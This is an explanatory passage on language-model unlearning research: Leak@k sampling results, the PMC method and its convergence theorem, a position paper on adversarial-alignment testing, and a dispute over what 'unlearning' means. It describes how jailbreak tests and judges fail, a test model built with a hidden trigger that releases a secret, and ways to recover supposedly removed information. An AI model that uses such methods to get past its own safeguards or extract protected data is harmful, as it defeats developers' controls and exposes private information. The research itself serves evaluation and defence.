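The experiments covered TOFU, news articles and multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, with 2023 and 2024 models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. For TOFU, the team replaced ROUGE-L with a classifier that checks whether an answer implies the correct one. ROUGE-L had given a score of 0.8 to an answer that named fantasy as an author's genre instead of historical fiction.

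Leakage rose with *k* for nearly all methods, but it depended strongly on a setting called top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together reach a given probability. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with *k* when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1. With both settings at 1, the results were:

| Model | Leak in 1 answer | Leak in 128 answers | Retain-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
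| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 62.2% | 0.382 |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% | 0.369 |
| NPO with entropy loss | 24.6% | 76.4% | 0.377 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% | 0.350 |
| PMC | 1.0% | 14.9% | 0.235 |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% | 0.397 |

BLUR-NPO is an earlier method from the same group, and PMC (partial model collapse) is the method that Scholten and co-authors proposed in 2025.

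The retrained model never saw the forget set, yet at least one of its 128 answers was right for 62 percent of the questions. Some answers, such as an author's genre, are easy to guess in 128 attempts. In the news experiments, a model retrained without the article about bus route 666 to Hel in Poland still produced the route's new number, 669, within 64 answers. A high leak@128 score therefore does not by itself show that a model has kept the information. NPO leaked clearly more than the retrained model, but BLUR-NPO leaked less, so the conclusion that almost all methods fail to make models forget is stronger than these results justify.

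In this test, the model leaked slightly more with the entropy loss than with NPO alone, and its leakage tripled when the number of answers rose from one to 128. If the loss had made the model answer consistently, repeating the question would have made little difference. But this was not a full test of the 2024 method. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe no temperature step and used a tenth of the original learning rate. Even the greedy answers leaked more often than with NPO alone (25.2 percent against 19.0 percent), which suggests that the training had removed less information.

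On the biology questions, NPO showed no rise in leakage, but it had damaged the model so badly that its free-form answers were gibberish.

The group's own method, RULE, repeatedly samples answers during training, finds those that leak, adds them to the forget set and trains the model against them. It worked much less well on the news articles, where the average ROUGE-L score of the most revealing answer rose from 0.15 when one answer was sampled to 0.68 when 128 were. On TOFU, RULE leaked little, but it trains on the test questions and may leak more when they are reworded.

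## Unlearning through a model's own answers, and a position on alignment research (2025 to 2026)

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, February 2025) is a position paper that applies lessons from robustness research to language models. Its seven authors are from Munich, Montreal and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is the fullest known statement on alignment research that Scholten has co-written, but it doesn't identify who contributed which argument.

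### Lessons from a decade of broken defences

The group uses "adversarial alignment" to mean a model's ability to keep to its intended behaviour when someone manipulates its input. They fear that research on it will repeat the history of research on image classifiers. After 2014, researchers proposed many defences against adversarial perturbations, but most failed once others tested them properly, often with standard attacks that predated them. Later studies broke more than 50 defences from leading conferences. Many had seemed to work only because they hid information that attacks needed. Schwinn and colleagues blame a narrow focus on improving benchmark results, which left later researchers little to build on.

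They expect language models to be harder to test. A tester of an image classifier only has to check whether the label changed, but a tester of a language model must first decide what counts as harmful (a question about alignment) and then measure how easily an attacker can cause it (a question about robustness). Some benchmarks mix the two. For example, one counts copyright violations as security failures, so a model whose developer never trained it to avoid copying text gets a lower overall robustness score even when nobody attacks it. Many studies also use a second language model to judge the answers. These judges are often barely better than guessing, and a company can change a proprietary judge between two studies.

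Weak attacks are another problem. A strong attack on an undefended image classifier nearly always succeeds, so a failure suggests that the test is faulty. Automatic attacks on language models often fail even without a defence, and human testers do better, so a model that withstands automatic attacks may still be easy to break. Testing is also expensive, so independent researchers are less likely to recheck published defences. If a company's model suddenly resists a known attack, outsiders can't tell whether the model has improved or a new filter is blocking the attack.

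In principle, certificates could settle such questions, but most either never scaled to large datasets or needed far more computation, and a wide gap remained between their guarantees and what attacks achieved. Schwinn and colleagues expect the size of language models and the complexity of language to widen this gap, so they consider reliable experiments even more important. Their expectation is based on experience and doesn't show that such certificates are impossible. Scholten's 2024 bounds can't serve as robustness certificates because they hold only for a fixed prompt, and a certificate would have to cover every prompt an attacker might write.

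The group proposes studying smaller problems separately. One test could check only whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which software can detect much more reliably than harm in general. Another could use a model trained to withhold a secret key unless it receives a hidden trigger. The tester then knows that a successful input exists and can recognise success without a judge. The group wants academics to concentrate on open models, including small ones with about 7 billion parameters, and asks companies to give researchers access to versions of their models that don't change. It also wants reviewers to prefer well-documented methods in shared benchmarks to the newest ones, and to discourage attacks without public code.

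Schwinn and colleagues also present the case for broader, more realistic tests. Companies combine their models with filters and user monitoring, so testing the model alone can miss weaknesses in the whole system. People have found that simple changes of wording get past the safeguards of most leading models, a weakness that automatic attacks had not revealed. Many threats to AI agents are still too poorly understood to define neat tests for them. Results on small open models may also soon be outdated.

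These objections limit what a simple test can show about a commercial product. But they don't make a broad test with an unreliable judge more informative, and the group proposes using simple tests alongside realistic ones. The group promised to review its arguments after a year or more and invited critics to take part. It also wrote that technical means alone seem unlikely to solve the robustness problem completely.

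Scholten also co-wrote a paper, led by Tim Beyer, which shows that safety tests understate the risk when they leave out repeated sampling. The Technical University of Munich group announced the paper for ICLR 2026.

### How partial model collapse works

In July 2025, Scholten, Xhonneux, Günnemann and Schwinn proposed partial model collapse (PMC) in a paper later published at ICLR 2026. Most earlier unlearning methods train a model to give the unwanted answers a lower probability. They object that this reuses the private data and pushes the model away from one answer without training it toward another.

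Model collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. *A gentle introduction to collapse-based machine unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a lottery machine. In a very small version, the machine holds one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and refills the machine with the two colours drawn. Half the time both draws have the same colour, and the other colour is gone for good. If every refill also includes extra blue balls, the collapse is only partial, because red can still disappear but blue can't.

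For a language model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each question in the forget set.
2. Give each answer a reward, which is higher the less it resembles the model's original answer.
3. Choose one answer, favouring high rewards.
4. Train the model on the chosen answers and on the correct answers from the retain set, then repeat.

Each round of training minimises this sum:

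λ × average of −log p(x | q) over the retain set + average of −log p(x̂ | q) over the forget questions

Here q is a question, x its correct answer, x̂ the chosen sample, and p the probability that the model gives to an answer. A larger λ protects the model's other abilities but can weaken the unlearning.

The probability of choosing an answer with reward r is proportional to e^(r/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the choice favours high rewards. If three answers have rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and τ is 0.25, the values of e^(r/τ) are about 1.5, 7.4 and 36.6. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 3, 16 and 80 percent. Lower temperatures worked better in the experiments, so Scholten and colleagues took the answer with the highest reward.

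A small preference can become decisive when the procedure is repeated. Suppose a model answers "Lisbon" 90 percent of the time and "unknown" 10 percent, and "unknown" has the higher reward. With two samples per round, the procedure chooses "Lisbon" only if both samples are "Lisbon", which happens 81 percent of the time. If training reproduces this share exactly, "Lisbon" falls to 66 percent in the next round, then to 43, 19 and 3 percent.

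The convergence theorem generalises this example. For every forget question, the average of e^r over the model's answers approaches its maximum, and the variance approaches zero. The theorem assumes that rewards have an upper limit, that no question belongs to both the forget and retain distributions, and that the original model has some chance of giving an answer with the maximum reward. It also assumes perfect training, with no errors from finite samples or limited model capacity.

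The lottery machine collapses because sampling errors make colours disappear. The last assumption rules out such errors, so in the theorem only selection changes the model's answers. With only one sample per question, there would be nothing to select, and the answers would stay the same.

The theorem also guarantees a high reward, but not that the secret is gone. The main reward is 1 minus the ROUGE-L overlap with the original answer. If that answer is "The author was born in Lisbon", the reply "Portugal's capital" reveals the secret but earns the full reward of 1 because it shares no words with the original.

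### What the experiments found

Scholten and colleagues tested PMC on Phi-1.5, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12b-it, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. They used TOFU's largest forget set, which has 400 questions. They compared PMC with methods that included gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and training the model to say "I don't know". To make the comparison fair, they tried 100 configurations of each method and ran every configuration five times.

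PMC gave the best combinations of forgetting and remaining performance. Llama also stopped answering reworded versions of the forget questions, although it had trained only on the original wording. On three general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the largest loss was Phi's drop from 76 to 69 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. No other score fell by more than 2.2 percentage points. These losses were measured against the models before they had learned the TOFU answers, so the initial training may have caused part of them.

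For the worst-case test, the group sampled 100 answers per question from Llama and kept the one that overlapped most with the correct answer. After PMC, the answers to almost all forget questions had no similarity to the correct ones, while existing methods leaked considerably. The model trained to say "I don't know" also leaked little when sampled. A second test bypassed its refusals and showed that it still held much of the information, while PMC withstood this test too.

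This result needs some caution because it comes from one run per method, and Llama's answers to forget questions had collapsed to empty text, which can't overlap with anything. In the independent Leak@k experiments, PMC also leaked less than every other method except RULE, but its retain-set score fell by more than a third. The finding of low leakage is therefore fairly well supported, but PMC can reduce general performance more than its inventors' own tests suggest.

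The experiments also revealed side effects of NPO. A model made to forget that John Doe is a carpenter should still be able to use the word "carpenter" elsewhere. The group looked at words in 100 Wikipedia passages that also occur in the forget set. Compared with a model trained only on the retain set, NPO lowered the probability of these words by 0.12 on average. With PMC, the changes were small and averaged about zero.

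Suppressing an answer can also expose it. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions and reworded the correct options. When an NPO model assigned one option an extremely low probability, that option was often the correct one, so someone could recover the suppressed answer by picking the least likely option. PMC showed no such pattern. The NPO result may not apply to every method that trains on the unwanted answers.

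The main practical drawback of PMC is the amount of sampling it requires. With ten samples per question and 20 passes through the data, a model has to generate 80,000 answers to forget 400. In an early version of the paper, an average run took almost five hours for Phi and about seven and a half for Llama. The current version includes a faster variant of PMC.

Training was also less predictable than the theorem suggests. Llama reached the maximum reward within 50 training steps, but Phi and Gemma sometimes settled on answers with lower rewards, possibly because the best answers were too rare to appear among the samples. A standard technique for saving memory, which in principle should not affect the results, led to entirely different training runs. This is an example of the reproducibility problem that the position paper describes.

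The theorem does not determine how an unlearned model will answer. In their blog post, Scholten and colleagues report refusals, gibberish and invented facts. One model answered, "Aw, shucks, I'm just a language model." An invented birthplace hides the real one but gives the user false information about a person. Developers can change the reward to favour other answers, but how to obtain suitable ones reliably is still an open question.

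The group did not test whether further training brings the information back, or how well PMC withstands stronger attacks designed to recover it. They tried the method on news articles by having the model rewrite the ends of sentences, but considered the benchmark too weak to support conclusions.

### Does the method avoid the secret?

Scholten and colleagues present PMC as needing no unlearning target, meaning no copy of the answer to be removed. The training formula contains only the forget questions and the model's own samples, but the main reward compares each sample with the model's original answer, which may contain the information to be removed. In the TOFU experiments it usually did, since the models' answers to forget questions before unlearning had ROUGE-L scores of 0.92 to 0.99 against the correct text.

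The group replies that PMC never trains the model on the correct answer from the dataset, and that the developer doesn't need access to the original data. Other methods train on private information directly, so they can even insert it into a model that didn't already contain it. Not needing the original data is an advantage when it is no longer available or the developer isn't allowed to use it. However, the developer still has to generate the original answer and keep it during unlearning. The sample chosen for training can also contain the secret, as it would if every sampled answer named Lisbon.

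An alternative reward avoids the comparison with the original answer and instead favours the sample that shares the fewest word sequences with the other samples (measured by self-BLEU). In a test with Llama, this preserved more of the model's general performance. The group read some of the resulting answers and the information seemed to be gone, but they said a proper evaluation would need a judge that understands the answers' meaning. PMC can therefore probably work without the original answer, though there is much less evidence for this version.

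### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

In their ICML 2026 paper *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No object to how researchers use the word "unlearning" for language models. They want to reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely defined set of training examples. The unlearned model should be nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without those examples. They let researchers choose how to measure similarity, but require the comparison to be with a retrained model or the best available substitute.

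This definition covers the data's effects on a model's behaviour as well as the model's ability to repeat the data. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission and later has to make it unlearn them. If the model refuses to reproduce any of the solutions but is still better at mathematics because of them, it has not unlearned them. Similarly, unlearning poisoned training data means removing the behaviour it caused, and Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing methods often failed to do so.

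They classify PMC as "knowledge editing" because it trains a model to give replacement answers. The category is an imperfect fit, since editing normally starts with a replacement someone has chosen, while PMC finds one among the model's samples. But their main point applies. In the Leak@k experiments, the model trained with PMC gave the correct answer far less often than a model retrained without the forget set, which could still guess. This is better for keeping a secret but further from the behaviour of a model that never saw the data.

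Scholten and colleagues partly anticipate this criticism by calling their unlearning "empirical" and aiming only to stop a model from producing certain information. Yoon and colleagues accept this as a useful aim that is often sufficient. They also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if authors qualify it clearly and test what they claim. But Scholten and colleagues also write of "erasing the influence of a forget distribution" and of provably achieving unlearning. Their main experiments measure answers, and their theorem concerns rewards, so neither supports the broader claim.

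The distinction matters in practice when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a little extra training, or just storing the weights at lower precision, brought back information that other methods had supposedly removed.
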